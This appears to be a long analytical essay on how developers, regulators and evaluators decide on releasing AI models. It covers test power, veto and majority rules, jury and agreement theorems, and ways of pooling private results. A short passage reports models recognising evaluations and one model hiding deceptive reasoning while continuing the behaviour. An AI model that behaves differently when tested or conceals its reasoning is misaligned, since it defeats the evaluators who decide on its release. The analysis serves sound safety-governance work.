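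The test must also have been possible to fail. If every model passes, a pass leaves the risk at 10%. The developer should say beforehand which result would count as failure and what it would do in response. If it would still want release after a failure, the regulator should rely on the test records and give little weight to the developer's summary.

The most useful number is the share of dangerous models that would pass the test. The table shows the largest share a regulator can tolerate if every safe model passes. That share is (1 − p)/p × t/(1 − t), where p is the probability that the model is dangerous before the test and t is the highest probability the regulator will accept after a pass.

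| Starting risk | Limit of 1% | Limit of 2% | Limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 39% | 100% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% | 47% |
| 20% | 4% | 8% | 21% |

Where the table gives 100%, the regulator would consent without a test. If the test also flags some safe models, the tolerable share is smaller. For example, if it flags 5% of safe models, a tolerable share of 18.4% falls to 17.4%.

Testers can estimate the share of dangerous models that a test passes by building models with a known dangerous skill and checking how many the test catches. If it catches all of 15 such models, they can be 95% confident that it passes fewer than about 18% of models like these. To show with the same confidence that it passes fewer than 4%, they would need to build more than 70 and have the test catch them all. The estimate becomes less reliable the more the models they built differ from the ones they worry about.

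The reviewer can check whether the model could recognise the test by asking for the same tasks in a form that resembles ordinary use and comparing the results. A large difference would be reason to discount the original pass. The model's written reasoning may also mention a test, as Claude 3.7's did, but the absence of such mentions is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise it. Kovařík and colleagues report that when OpenAI penalised its o3 model for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually stopped showing signs of that reasoning but continued the behaviour.

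## Pooling private results when any party can block

Even when the developer chooses the test, a published result gives everyone the same evidence to discuss. But often each party runs its own test, and a confidentiality agreement or classification rule stops it from telling the others what it found. Each veto holder then has to decide, without knowing the others' results, whether to consent.

### What the others' consent reveals

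Suppose three evaluators can each block a model. Each will accept up to a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and initially puts that chance at 10%. Each privately runs the test from the running example, which flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones, and errors in the three tests are independent.

An evaluator whose test raises a flag puts the risk at 64%, high enough to veto if she considers only her own result. But her veto affects the outcome only if the other two consent, because otherwise the model stays unreleased whatever she does. If they consent only after clean results, then whenever her veto matters, both of their results were clean. Two clean results and her flag together put the risk at 7.3%, which is within her limit, so she waives her veto.

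A party is *pivotal* when its choice decides the outcome, given what the others do. The evaluator reasons as if she were pivotal because her choice makes no difference in any other case.

If all three reason this way, they consent even after flags, so their consent no longer suggests a clean result. The flagged evaluator's estimate returns to 64%, and she loses her reason to consent. There is an *equilibrium*, a pattern of behaviour in which no evaluator can do better by changing only her own choices, when each flagged evaluator waives her veto one time in 21. The others' consent then lowers her estimate to exactly 10%, where she is indifferent between blocking and consenting.

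The table compares four ways of deciding on 1,000 models, 100 of them dangerous. A tolerance of 10% means the evaluators count a safe release as 1 and a dangerous one as −9.

| How the evaluators decide | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each vetoes after a flag | 772 | 0.8 | 764 |
| Each waives one flag in 21 | 777 | 1.3 | 765 |
| One always consents, the others veto after a flag | 812 | 4 | 776 |
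| All share results and block after two or more flags | 893 | 10.4 | 800 |

The third arrangement ignores one evaluator's test, but it beats the first two because two tests raise fewer false alarms than three. It is also an equilibrium. The evaluator who always consents has no reason to start vetoing, because the risk is only 7.3% when her test raises a flag and the other two are clean. Each of the others vetoes when her own test raises a flag, because she can rely on only one other clean result and the risk is then 27%.

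Sharing results is best by the evaluators' own standard. Because they have the same tolerance, they all want the same decision once they have seen the three results, so none of them gains by lying. Compared with a veto after every flag, sharing releases about 122 more safe models and 10 more dangerous ones. Anyone with a tolerance below 7.3% would prefer the evaluators to veto after every flag without sharing results.

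Three evaluators with a stricter limit of 5% would not have this problem. One flag would be enough to block the model even after two clean results, so each could safely veto on her own flag. But adding evaluators brings the problem back. With four, one flag and three clean results leave a risk of 1.6%, so even evaluators with a 2% limit would have reason to waive some vetoes.

### Why a larger jury can make more mistakes

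Jurors face the same problem when a conviction needs a unanimous vote. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who each have a private, independent impression of the evidence. They all require the same degree of certainty to convict, and they vote once without talking.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that requiring a unanimous vote to convict can make juries likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, even though the rule seems to protect the innocent. They also show that adding jurors can increase the chance of convicting an innocent defendant. As the jury grows, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero if conviction requires only a fixed share of the votes, but not if it requires unanimity.

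Releasing a dangerous model corresponds to convicting an innocent defendant. With 12 evaluators, the veto of an evaluator whose private result flags the model changes the outcome only if the other 11 consent, so in the symmetric equilibrium she waives it 71% of the time. The group then releases 4.1% of dangerous models, up from 1.3% with three evaluators, and blocks 16% of safe ones, up from 14%. As the number of evaluators grows without limit, these rates approach 5.2% and 17%.

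The evaluators could ignore this reasoning and each veto whenever their own test flags a model. Twelve evaluators doing this would release almost no dangerous models, but they would block 46% of the safe ones. If they instead shared their results and released a model when at most four of them had flagged it, they would make each kind of mistake less than 0.1% of the time, so most of the loss comes from not sharing results.

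Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that real jurors, unlike those in this model, can talk to each other and can fail to agree, which leads to a mistrial. He identified conditions under which adding either feature to the model leads jurors to vote honestly in equilibrium. When they do, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule.

A small change to the example shows how something like a mistrial could help. Suppose a single veto sends the model for one more independent test, whose result is final, while two vetoes block it. If the other two evaluators consent, an evaluator whose test flagged the model can either allow immediate release, which carries a 7.3% risk and is worth 0.27 times as much as a safe release, or veto and trigger another test, which is worth 0.75 times as much. She vetoes unless the delay would lose nearly half the value of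 a safe release. Only 13% of models would need the extra test. This suggests that a veto should trigger further investigation where possible, since evaluators will use it more honestly if it isn't final.

### Honest talk between parties who disagree

Evaluators who are free to talk can tell each other what they found. Coughlan modelled discussion as a straw poll before the binding vote. According to Austen-Smith and Feddersen's *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules* (2005), he found that members report honestly under any voting rule if they would all make the same decision given the same evidence. He also found that no rule allows the straw poll to bring out all the information when members are known to differ.

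To see why, suppose one of the three evaluators still has a limit of 10%, but the other two now have limits of 5%. The lenient evaluator's test raises a flag, and nobody can check her report. If she reports the flag, the other two will block the model even if their own results are clean, because the risk is then 7.3%. If she claims a clean result and theirs are clean too, they will put the risk at 0.1% and consent. She prefers release at 7.3%, which is below her limit, so she falsely reports a clean result.

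She risks nothing by lying, because the model stays blocked if either of the others reports a flag, and she could also veto it herself. The strict evaluators understand this and ignore her report. They release whatever passes their own two tests, which is worth 736 to them per 1,000 models, compared with 756 if they could rely on her report.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove a general version of this result. Under a unanimity rule, members can share everything honestly only if they all know they would always agree after seeing the same evidence. Uncertainty about each other's tolerances doesn't help, because a member who lies in the discussion can still use her veto if the truth turns out worse than she expected.

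Under majority rule, uncertainty about each other's preferences can lead people to share their private information truthfully. In Austen-Smith and Feddersen's example, three jurors each have a private signal that is right with probability p. Cautious jurors want to convict only if all three signals point to guilt, while the others want to convict if at least one does. Each juror is cautious with probability q and knows her own type but not the types of the others.

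Consider a less cautious juror whose signal points to innocence. If she claims that it points to guilt, she may persuade two cautious jurors with guilty signals to convict, which she would like. But she may also mislead two jurors like herself into convicting a defendant whom all three signals suggest is innocent, and she could not stop them. She tells the truth if

((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p)/((1 − p)³ + p³).

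If the signals are right 80% of the time, this holds when q is at most 64%. By the same reasoning, cautious jurors tell the truth when q is at least 36%. Everyone can therefore be honest under majority rule when q is between 36% and 64%. Under unanimity, the less cautious juror lies at any value of q, because she can always acquit by herself.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen conclude that asking people to declare their biases before a discussion can make them less willing to share what they know. This is an argument against publishing each member's tolerance when a committee of evaluators votes by majority. The argument is weaker when every member has a veto, because members would not be fully honest even if their tolerances were secret. Publishing tolerances also helps the developer learn how much evidence it needs.

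Feddersen had already suspected that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought" (quoted in Chen, 2002, *Judging the Jury Vote*).

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) study which outcomes a group can reach when its members can talk before voting, over any number of rounds and through public or private messages. Every voting rule short of unanimity allows the same set of outcomes. The members can settle on a decision while they talk and then all vote for it, and nobody gains by voting differently because one vote cannot change the result. Under unanimity, a single unhappy member can break the agreement, so only some of those outcomes remain possible.

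As *Deliberation and Voting Rules* points out, that result depends on everyone voting the same way after the discussion, including members who dislike the decision. Gerardi and Yariv anticipate part of this objection, showing that the result doesn't require members to vote in ways that could never benefit them, as long as nobody supports one side whatever the evidence. But the result concerns what groups could do, and a committee may still end up with a worse outcome than the best one its rule allows.

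Talking can help even when the parties are not fully honest. *Communication and Voting with Double-Sided Information* (Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani) studies two voters who must both agree, each with private information and private preferences. In equilibrium, the voters share some of what they know, and both benefit from talking. If only one can speak, the benefit is the same whichever one it is. A developer and a regulator could therefore gain from talking even if neither fully trusts what the other says.

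The pessimistic result also depends on how the members' pieces of information relate to one another. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement (2013) change the standard model to account for whether those pieces are consistent. Members with different preferences can then pool everything they know, which Coughlan had shown to be impossible in the standard model.

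### Replacing claims with records

The lenient evaluator can lie only because the others must take her word for her result. If she has to show a test record she cannot fake, the others can treat her silence as a flag, as long as they are sure she ran the test. The value to them then returns to 756.

Discussion can still go wrong when there are records, because people choose what to show and when to stop. *You All Need to Hear This* (Bauer and Haret, 2026) models a group that decides between two options by majority vote. Each member starts with a random sample of the available evidence and supports the option that more of it favours. After each vote, members who disagree with the majority disclose all their evidence for their own side, and everyone updates their views. The discussion ends when everyone agrees or no dissenter has anything new to show.

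In one example, five pieces of evidence support the better option and four support the worse one. Three people each see three pieces. Two people favour the better option, and the third, who has two pieces against it, shows those two pieces to the others. Both change their minds, so the group unanimously chooses the worse option. The discussion then ends because nobody disagrees, even though the group has not shared all the evidence.

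Large groups do better in this model. As the number of members grows, the discussion takes at most three rounds. The majority usually starts out right but may switch to the worse option once the dissenters disclose their evidence. If enough supporters of the better option remain, they then disclose their own evidence and are likely to win the group back. Bauer and Haret also find that the outcome is sensitive to how the evidence is distributed at the start. The results for large groups may not hold for a release committee with three members.

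Dissenters in this model disclose their evidence to win the vote, but an evaluator with a veto can block a release without winning it. A committee could require every member to submit a full test record before anyone gives an opinion. Members would then share their evidence even if they all agreed, and nobody could block a release while keeping her results secret.

### How people vote in the laboratory

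These theories make the demanding assumption that people work out what it would mean to be pivotal. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested whether they do. Participants in groups of three or six each received a private clue, then decided by majority or by unanimity, with or without a discussion beforehand.

Under a unanimity rule, a large fraction of people voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own clue pointed to innocence, roughly as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Their theory predicted the groups' decisions less accurately, which matters for a regulator, who cares more about which models get released than about how each evaluator reasons.

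According to Gerardi and Yariv, people in the experiment tended to reveal their clues during the discussion, but less fully than Coughlan's model predicts. The same review describes an experiment by Blinder and Morgan in which groups solved a statistical puzzle and a monetary policy problem, and could talk before voting. Groups that needed unanimity took about as long to decide as those that used majority rule, which is mild evidence against the common complaint that vetoes slow decisions down.

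In later experiments, the voting rule made little difference when talking was free, because people shared a great deal. When talking had a cost, they shared less and the voting rule mattered again. Only groups that had to reach a consensus kept discussing a lot. This partly favours unanimity where evaluators have to clear every disclosure with lawyers and security officers, because those reviews make sharing information harder.

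None of these experiments reproduces the conditions of a release decision. The experimenters set the accuracy of the participants' clues, while evaluators often don't know how reliable their own tests are. A person who has spent weeks on a test may also find it harder to ignore the result than someone who has just been given a clue.

### Separating a no from a veto

Under a unanimity rule, an evaluator can only approve or veto, and a veto is ambiguous. It may mean that her test found a possible problem, which the others should weigh against their own results, or that she would object whatever the test results were.

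*Get Rid of Unanimity* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2014) proposes a ballot with three options: yes, no and veto. A proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. In the model, some members want the same thing but have different information, while others prefer the status quo whatever the facts and always veto. Members of the first group vote as if the second did not exist, and they veto only when the information is strongly lopsided.

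In the original case, where all three evaluators have a limit of 10%, each votes yes after a clean result and no after a flag. One flag is outvoted and two block release, as the evaluators would have decided after sharing all their results. Majority voting without any discussion is worth 800 per 1,000 models, compared with 764 under unanimity if each evaluator vetoes after a flag.

The third option also lets stricter evaluators adjust their votes. If all three have a limit of 5%, one flag should block the model, so an evaluator who sees a flag votes veto instead of no. The value by their stricter standard is 756, the same as under unanimity. If each voted according to her own result under plain majority rule, the value would be only 696, because two evaluators who saw no flag would outvote one who did.

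Suppose one evaluator instead discovers that the model reproduces confidential records belonging to her agency. More safety tests would not change her mind. Under majority rule the other two could outvote her, but the three-option ballot lets her veto. Bouton and colleagues judge a voting rule by how often it makes the right decision, which is to adopt a reform if and only if the full information shows that the reform leaves nobody worse off. They prove that, by this measure, the three-option ballot does at least as well as both majority rule and unanimity for any mix of members, and strictly better than at least one of them.

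A body that already uses unanimity could introduce the ballot without making any member worse off, even after members know their own interests and information. It need only allow abstentions and require more yes votes than abstentions. Without the second rule, abstaining would have the same effect as voting yes, so the change would achieve nothing. Bouton and colleagues suggest that their results help explain the European Union's "constructive abstention", which lets a member state stand aside without blocking a common decision.

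In the model, members don't talk before voting. If they did, they could share all their information under unanimity or the three-option ballot, but not under majority rule. Members who always want the status quo can protect themselves with a veto, so they have no reason to lie about their evidence. Under majority rule, they would have to mislead the others to get their way.

Austen-Smith and Feddersen reach the opposite conclusion about vetoes because the members in their model disagree about how much evidence is enough. The lenient evaluator wants a release that the strict ones would refuse, and she cannot use her veto to obtain it. A veto therefore encourages honesty in people who want to block a release, but it removes a risk that people who want a release would otherwise take by lying. Lying to obtain a release is probably the more common problem in AI release decisions, since the developer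 usually wants the release and holds most of the evidence.

The three-option ballot also has a practical weakness. An evaluator who votes no and is outvoted may be blamed if the AI model turns out to be dangerous, and she could have avoided that blame by voting veto. If every flagged evaluator protects herself this way, the ballot works exactly like a unanimity rule. The voting model leaves this out because its members care only about the decision. A committee could discourage defensive vetoes by requiring a written reason for a veto but not for a no, and by recording no votes so that an outvoted evaluator can later show she objected.

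### When the rule-maker is stricter than the evaluators

So far, the evaluators' own tolerances have set the standard, but a legislature might want a stricter one than the evaluators it appoints would apply. Kattwinkel and Winter (2026), in *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, study a designer that sets the voting rule for a committee whose members all need less evidence than the designer to approve a proposal. If the designer and the committee would ever disagree about the same evidence, no rule can produce the decisions the designer would make if it saw that evidence itself.

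In one example, nine members each have a private signal about a proposal. The members would approve it after three favourable signals, but the designer wants five. If the designer requires five yes votes, the vote of a member with an unfavourable signal changes the outcome only when four others have favourable ones. She needs only three, so she votes yes despite her own signal.

The best rule for the designer approves a proposal only when the number of yes votes is neither too low nor too high. When the designer is much stricter than the members, the rule may reject a proposal that everyone supports. Kattwinkel and Winter compare this with a Talmudic rule under which a court acquitted a defendant in a death-penalty case if the judges unanimously found him guilty. Rejecting proposals that get a unanimous yes discourages lying, because a member who votes yes despite an unfavourable signal may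 make the vote unanimous and so cause the proposal to be rejected.

A milder version works for three evaluators with limits of 10% and a legislature with a limit of 5%. The legislature wants to block every model with a flag, but an evaluator with the only flag would rather hide it and get the model released. Suppose the legislature commits to releasing a random 5% of the models on which exactly one evaluator reports a flag. Hiding a flag is now dangerous, because if one other evaluator reports a flag, a model with two flags has a 5% chance of release. That chance is enough to keep all three evaluators honest, since 86% of models with two flags are dangerous.

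Under the lottery, the legislature loses only about 3 safe releases per 1,000 models. But a legislature is unlikely to defend releasing flagged models at random, and it would find it even harder to explain why unanimous approval had blocked a safe model. Requiring the test records would produce the same honesty without releasing any flagged models.

### The most optimistic and the most pessimistic error

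The original problem is reversed if any of the three evaluators can release the model alone. An evaluator with a clean result estimates the risk at 2.3% and wants to release the model. But her decision matters only if neither of the others releases it, which suggests that both have flags. With two flags and one clean result, the risk is 86%, so she should hold back.

This is the unilateralist's curse, which Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg discussed in 2016. If each of the three evaluators, again with limits of 10%, releases a model whenever her own test is clean, the group releases 49% of dangerous models and nearly all the safe ones. The value per 1,000 models is then 461, compared with 800 when they share results. Acting alone therefore loses 339, while a veto after every flag loses only about 36. The first loss is nearly ten times the second because the test misses dangerous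 models more often than it flags safe ones, and because a dangerous release counts nine times as much as a safe one.

If the evaluators cannot share their results, they can reduce the damage by agreeing that only one of them will decide. Releasing every model that passes that evaluator's test is worth 675. The agreement is easy to keep as long as the others reason as if they were pivotal. If an evaluator with a clean result sees that the chosen evaluator has not released the model, she can infer that the other test flagged it, which puts the risk at 27%.

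The same two problems arise when parties make estimates instead of running pass-or-fail tests. Suppose several parties look at the same evidence and estimate the net benefit of a release. Their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true benefit is −1, each party has a 16% chance of thinking the release would do good. If it is +1, each has a 16% chance of thinking it would do harm.

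| Number of parties | Any one can release: chance of releasing the harmful model | Any one can block: chance of blocking the beneficial model | All act on the average estimate: chance of each mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 58% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 82% | 82% | 0.08% |

The decision depends on the most optimistic estimate when any party can release, and on the most pessimistic estimate when any party can block. With ten parties, these estimates are on average 1.5 standard deviations too high and too low, respectively. Averaging the parties' estimates helps in both cases because errors in opposite directions cancel out, and it helps more as the number of parties grows.

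Averaging is the right method here because the parties judge the same evidence and differ only in their errors, but it gives the wrong answer when each party has its own evidence. In the three-evaluator case, one flag and two clean results lead to separate estimates of 64%, 2.3% and 2.3%. The evaluators would block the model based on the 23% average, even though the risk given all three results is 7.3%. If all three results were clean, the average would be 2.3%, but the risk given all three would be 0.1%.

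To combine separate evidence, the evaluators should start from the odds they all accepted before testing and multiply them by the strength of each result. The starting odds of danger are 1 to 9, or 0.11. A flag is 16 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, so it multiplies the odds by 16. A clean result multiplies them by 0.21. One flag and two clean results give odds of 0.079, or a 7.3% probability of danger. The evaluators have to share their results and the accuracy of their tests, because their final estimates alone don't show how much of their evidence overlaps.

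Neither method removes a mistake that everyone makes. If half the variance in the ten parties' errors comes from a source they share, such as a misleading account of the model from its developer, averaging leaves a 9% chance of each mistake, compared with 0.08% if their errors were independent. Adding more parties would barely reduce that chance.

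## Recognising when evidence cannot bring agreement

Pooled results settle a release decision only if the parties start with similar estimates of the risk, interpret the results the same way and want the same decision once they know the risk. Whichever condition fails, outsiders hear much the same argument, in which the developer says the model is safe enough and the regulator says it isn't.

### Three disagreements that look alike

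Suppose a developer publishes two clean results from the test in the running example. The developer puts the risk at 0.5% and wants to release the model, but the regulator refuses.

The parties may disagree about the facts. If the regulator's initial estimate were 40% instead of 10%, perhaps because of an incident with an earlier model, two clean results would lower it only to 2.9%, still above the regulator's 2% limit.

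The parties may disagree about how far to trust the evidence. Suppose the regulator also started at 10%, but thinks there is a one in five chance that this developer would publish clean results whatever its tests found. The regulator's estimate would then fall only to 2.7%.

Or they may disagree about how to value the outcome. The regulator might accept the 0.5% figure and still refuse because it objects to something other than the danger, such as the jobs the model would replace.

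| Why the regulator refuses | Its estimate after two clean results | After three | After ten | What could change its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: it started at 40% | 2.9% | 0.6% | Near zero | One more clean result |
| Trust: it suspects the developer hides flags | 2.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% | A clean result from a laboratory it trusts |
| Values: it would refuse even a safe model | 0.5% | 0.1% | Near zero | No safety test |

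When the regulator distrusts the developer, a long run of clean results eventually makes it more suspicious. Ten honest tests of a safe model would raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so a long run without any begins to suggest that the developer is hiding them. A single clean result from a laboratory the regulator trusts would reassure it more, lowering the regulator's estimate from 2.7% to 0.6%.

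Some disagreements about values are milder, in that both parties want safe models released and only their limits differ. More evidence can settle these disagreements if the available tests can move the belief out of the gridlock interval. A regulator with a limit of 0.05% would consent after four independent clean results.

To find out which disagreement they have, the parties can each write down, before the next test, their current estimate of the risk, what it would be after a clean result and after a flag, and the highest risk they would accept. If their current estimates match but their decisions differ, they disagree about values. To check whether they read the test the same way, they can convert their estimates to odds and compare how much a clean result changes each party's odds. A third clean result cuts the regulator's odds by 79%, the same as the developer's, when the dispute is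 about facts, but by only 7% when the regulator distrusts the source.

It also helps to ask whether a party would consent if it knew for certain that the model was safe. If it would not, more safety tests will not persuade it.

The answers may not be honest. An agency that can legally act only on safety grounds has a reason to present its worries about jobs as doubts about a test. Its behaviour can be more informative than its answers. If it says it distrusts the developer's laboratory, the developer can offer to repeat the test at a laboratory of the agency's choice. An agency that finds a new objection after every clean result probably has a different reason for refusing. A developer that relies on a test when the result is clean, but calls it unreliable when it finds a problem, probably isn't basing its position on the test either.

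A party can believe a developer's flags and doubt its clean results without contradiction, because a developer that wants release has no reason to invent a flag.

Disputes often mix all three. It makes sense to deal with distrust first, because more results from a source the regulator doesn't trust will do little to resolve a disagreement about the facts.

### When repeated evidence brings parties together

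Two parties can start from different beliefs and still agree about what a result means. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) calls such beliefs *concordant*. The regulator that started at 40% has odds of danger six times as high as the developer's, and that ratio stays the same after every result. After three clean results, though, the regulator's estimate is 0.6% and the developer's is 0.1%, so both consent to the release even though they still disagree about the risk.

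A party that starts out certain will never change its mind. More results also won't help if the parties read them in opposite ways. Suppose a developer and an evaluator both start with a 10% estimate that a model is dangerous, but the evaluator believes that dangerous models recognise the test and always pass it. Since safe models sometimes fail, a clean result slightly raises her estimate. After five clean results, the developer puts the risk below 0.01% and the evaluator puts it at 12.6%. A sixth would widen the gap, so they need evidence about the test, such as how many models deliberately made dangerous it catches.

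Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem seems to rule out lasting disagreements of this kind. According to LessWrong's *Aumann's agreement theorem*, two people must assign the same probability to a claim if they started with the same beliefs, reason correctly from evidence and have *common knowledge* of each other's current estimates. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

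Suppose a developer and a regulator both start with an estimate of 10%, and each privately runs one test. The developer's test is clean, so the developer announces a new estimate of 2.3%. The regulator's test raises a flag, so the regulator announces 64%. Each can work out the other's test result from the announced estimate, and both move to 27%.

Exchanging estimates brings two parties to agreement when they started with the same beliefs, know how accurate each other's tests are and believe what they hear. So if they have exchanged honest estimates and still differ, they probably started with different beliefs or read the evidence differently, or one of them has made a mistake.

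The parties can also agree on a probability without having used all their evidence. Suppose a safeguard fails exactly when two settings differ. The developer knows one setting, the evaluator knows the other, and each setting is equally likely to be on or off. Both put the chance of failure at 50%, and sharing that estimate changes neither party's view. If they shared the settings instead, they would know whether the safeguard fails.

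Aumann's theorem is also only about probabilities. If everyone agreed on 10%, the developer would still want release and the regulator would still refuse.

### When information reveals who will lose

More information can even destroy an agreement. Suppose releasing a model needs the consent of a health agency and a finance agency. The model will strengthen the software that one agency relies on and expose weaknesses in the other's, so one will gain 3 and the other will lose 1. Each agency thinks it is equally likely to be the one that gains or the one that loses. Each therefore expects to gain 1, so both consent.

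If a test identifies the loser before the vote, that agency blocks the release and both get nothing. On average, each agency would have been better off without the test. A less accurate test would do no damage if it left each agency with at most a 75% chance of losing, because both would still consent.

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, study the same problem under majority voting, with trade reform as their example. In a hypothetical country of 100 people, 10 work in an industry that a reform will help. Another 20 will gain by moving into that industry, but nobody knows who they will be. The 30 winners gain 0.3 each and the 70 losers lose 0.067 each. Everyone outside the industry expects to gain 0.015 on average, so the reform passes unanimously. Once the losers know who they are, a majority wants to repeal it.

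Uncertainty can also block a reform that would have proved popular. Suppose 40 of 100 voters are sure to gain 0.2 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 0.2 and 40 will lose 0.2, but none of them knows which group they will be in. Each of these 60 expects to lose 0.067 on average and votes against the reform, so it fails by 60 votes to 40, although 60 of the 100 voters would have gained from it.

Fernandez and Rodrik point out that these two mistakes have different consequences. Voters who adopt a reform learn who lost from it and can reverse it, but voters who reject one learn nothing from it and so keep rejecting it. The resulting bias towards the status quo may help explain why businesses in South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed trade reforms that they later defended.

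If withdrawing a model also needs everyone's consent, the agency that gained 3 will refuse, and the agency that lost will be unable to get the model withdrawn. Letting the losing agency order a withdrawal would protect it, but could make others less willing to agree to deployment. Fernandez and Rodrik show that people who must invest before they benefit may reject a reform they expect to be temporary that they would have accepted as permanent. A published comment on their work, also titled *Resistance to Reform* (2004), adds that people move into the activities a reform favours and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it had they known beforehand how they would fare. Customers who build products on a new model may similarly come to defend it.

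### Why a deadline on gathering information can help

The two agencies could avoid the problem by voting before anyone knows who will lose. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) explains why they may wait too long. In its model, two factions must both approve a project that costs each of them c and brings a benefit of 1 to only one of them. While they wait, news may arrive at any moment and reveal which one benefits, after which the other blocks the project permanently. Before then, they can agree only while each has at least a probability c of benefiting. For the health and finance agencies, whose gains and losses are in the ratio 3 to 1, c is one quarter.

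The delay arises because one kind of news tends to arrive sooner than the other. In the simplest case, news that the health agency will gain may come at any time, while news that the finance agency will gain never comes before the release. As time passes without news, the finance agency becomes more likely to be the winner, so it holds out for better odds. The health agency grows more pessimistic, so it has no reason to wait and votes yes from the start.

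The finance agency cannot delay indefinitely, because the health agency will withdraw its support once its chance of gaining falls below 25%. If waiting does no harm, the finance agency consents just before that point. If the health agency was going to gain, there is a two in three chance that the news has come out by then and ended the deal.

Starting from even odds, the project now goes ahead only two times in three. The finance agency's average gain rises from 1 to 1.33, while the health agency's falls from 1 to 0. If a deadline forced them to decide at once, each would again gain 1 on average.

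Oddly, the model implies that a worse project can be more likely to pass. If the cost to each agency rose by 0.6, the winner would gain 2.4 and the loser would lose 1.6. The health agency would then withdraw its support at 40% instead of 25%, so the finance agency would have to consent sooner, and the chance of approval would rise from 67% to 83%.

Ginzburg judges decision rules by adding up everyone's gains and losses. By that measure, a minimum waiting period never helps and a deadline often does. The exception is when the project is costly and the faction that grows pessimistic is small, because a deadline helps that faction but harms the larger one. In the example, a deadline stops being worthwhile if the finance agency represents more than three quarters of the people affected.

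This result does not justify rushing safety tests. In Ginzburg's model, the news reveals who will lose from the project, which is equally good overall whoever loses. Most tests of AI models are meant to find out whether the release is a mistake for everyone. Parties that would all make the same decision if they knew the truth should want that information, as long as getting it doesn't take too much time or money. But one test can provide both kinds of information. A test that measures how well a model breaks into networks will probably also show whose networks are weakest.

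### What the general theorems cover

Several well-known theorems seem to rule out agreement between parties with private information. Their assumptions differ, and most of the theorems only partly fit a release decision.

Milgrom and Stokey's *no-trade theorem* is about people who might trade on private news, such as a grain dealer with an early report on the harvest. They show that private news alone gives such people no reason to trade if four conditions hold:

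- before the news arrived, no trade could have made someone better off without making someone else worse off;
- nobody likes risk for its own sake;
- everyone agrees on how to interpret the news;
- it is common knowledge that everyone finds the proposed trade acceptable.

Two sides with different private evidence may still not trade, because each side's willingness to trade is evidence that the trade is bad for the other. In one example, two people consider betting a dollar, and each has private evidence that gives them a two in three chance of winning. Once each works out when the other would accept, the bet can happen only in a case where their chances are even. Anyone even slightly averse to risk then declines. An economist named this result after Groucho Marx, who joked that he would never join a club that would accept him.

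A release decision resembles a bet between traders, but the two usually differ in what the parties can gain. Traders who bet divide a fixed amount, while everyone gains from the release of a safe model, so leaving it unreleased fails the theorem's first condition. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a developer and a regulator can never agree. Its reasoning is still useful, since the evaluators who shared the power to block a release also had to ask what the others' consent revealed.

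The theorem applies more closely to a release decision when leaving the model unreleased is best for the group as a whole, whatever the facts turn out to be. Chen, Fey and Ramsay (2017) apply this kind of reasoning to committees in *A Nonspeculation Theorem with an Application to Committee Design*. Suppose a release would give one agency a payoff of 1 and the other −3, and a developer privately tells each agency that it will be the one to gain. Each agency can guarantee itself zero by always refusing, so neither will follow a policy that loses on average. But the two payoffs from any release add up to −2, so if releases ever happened, at least one agency would lose on average. The release therefore never happens, whatever the developer tells them.

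Chen and colleagues find that this protection can fail when a proposal needs fewer than all the votes. It can also fail under unanimity if some alternative would be better than the status quo, because members may accept the risk of a bad outcome for the chance of a good one. Such an alternative normally exists with AI models, so the protection mainly applies to releases that would harm the group in every case.

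*Durable* decision rules are more directly relevant. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) consider people who each have private information and could vote to replace the rule that governs their decision. A rule is efficient if no other workable rule would be better for everyone. In one of their examples, everyone might still vote to reject an efficient rule. A durable rule can survive such a vote, and Holmstrom and Myerson prove that some rules are both efficient and durable.

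Suppose the health and finance agencies have signed a binding agreement to release the model and can cancel it only if both agree. The health agency then privately learns that it will lose from the release and proposes to cancel. The finance agency infers from this proposal that it must be the one to gain, and refuses, so the agreement stands. A regulator's promise to consent after three clean results would likewise have to remain binding after the regulator learns something privately.

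The theorem assumes that people already have their private information when they vote on the rule. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (Crawford, 1985) examines how much it matters whether they commit to a rule before or after they get that information. For AI releases, it seems wiser to agree on the tests and limits before anyone has results, when no party knows which rule would favour it.

Refusing a rule can also reveal information. If a developer rejects a new testing rule, the regulator may suspect that the developer expects to fail, and may then apply the old rule more strictly. *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (Cramton and Palfrey, 1990) shows that such inferences can make a new arrangement easier or harder to agree on.

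*Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) shows how agreement can fail when many parties hold a veto. Each party privately knows how much it would gain or lose, and these values are independent. Under mild conditions, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile proposal falls towards zero as the number of parties grows. This can happen even if everyone knows the proposal is worthwhile.

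Suppose each party independently has a 90% chance of gaining 3 and a 10% chance of losing 1. The chance that nobody loses is 73% with three parties but only 0.5% with fifty. Having the winners compensate the losers would not solve this with fifty parties, because a winner could claim to be a loser and collect the payment with little effect on whether the proposal passes. To remove the incentive to lie, the group would have to pay everyone the same amount. Losers need at least 1 to consent, so everyone would have to receive at least 1, and no party would be left to fund the payments.

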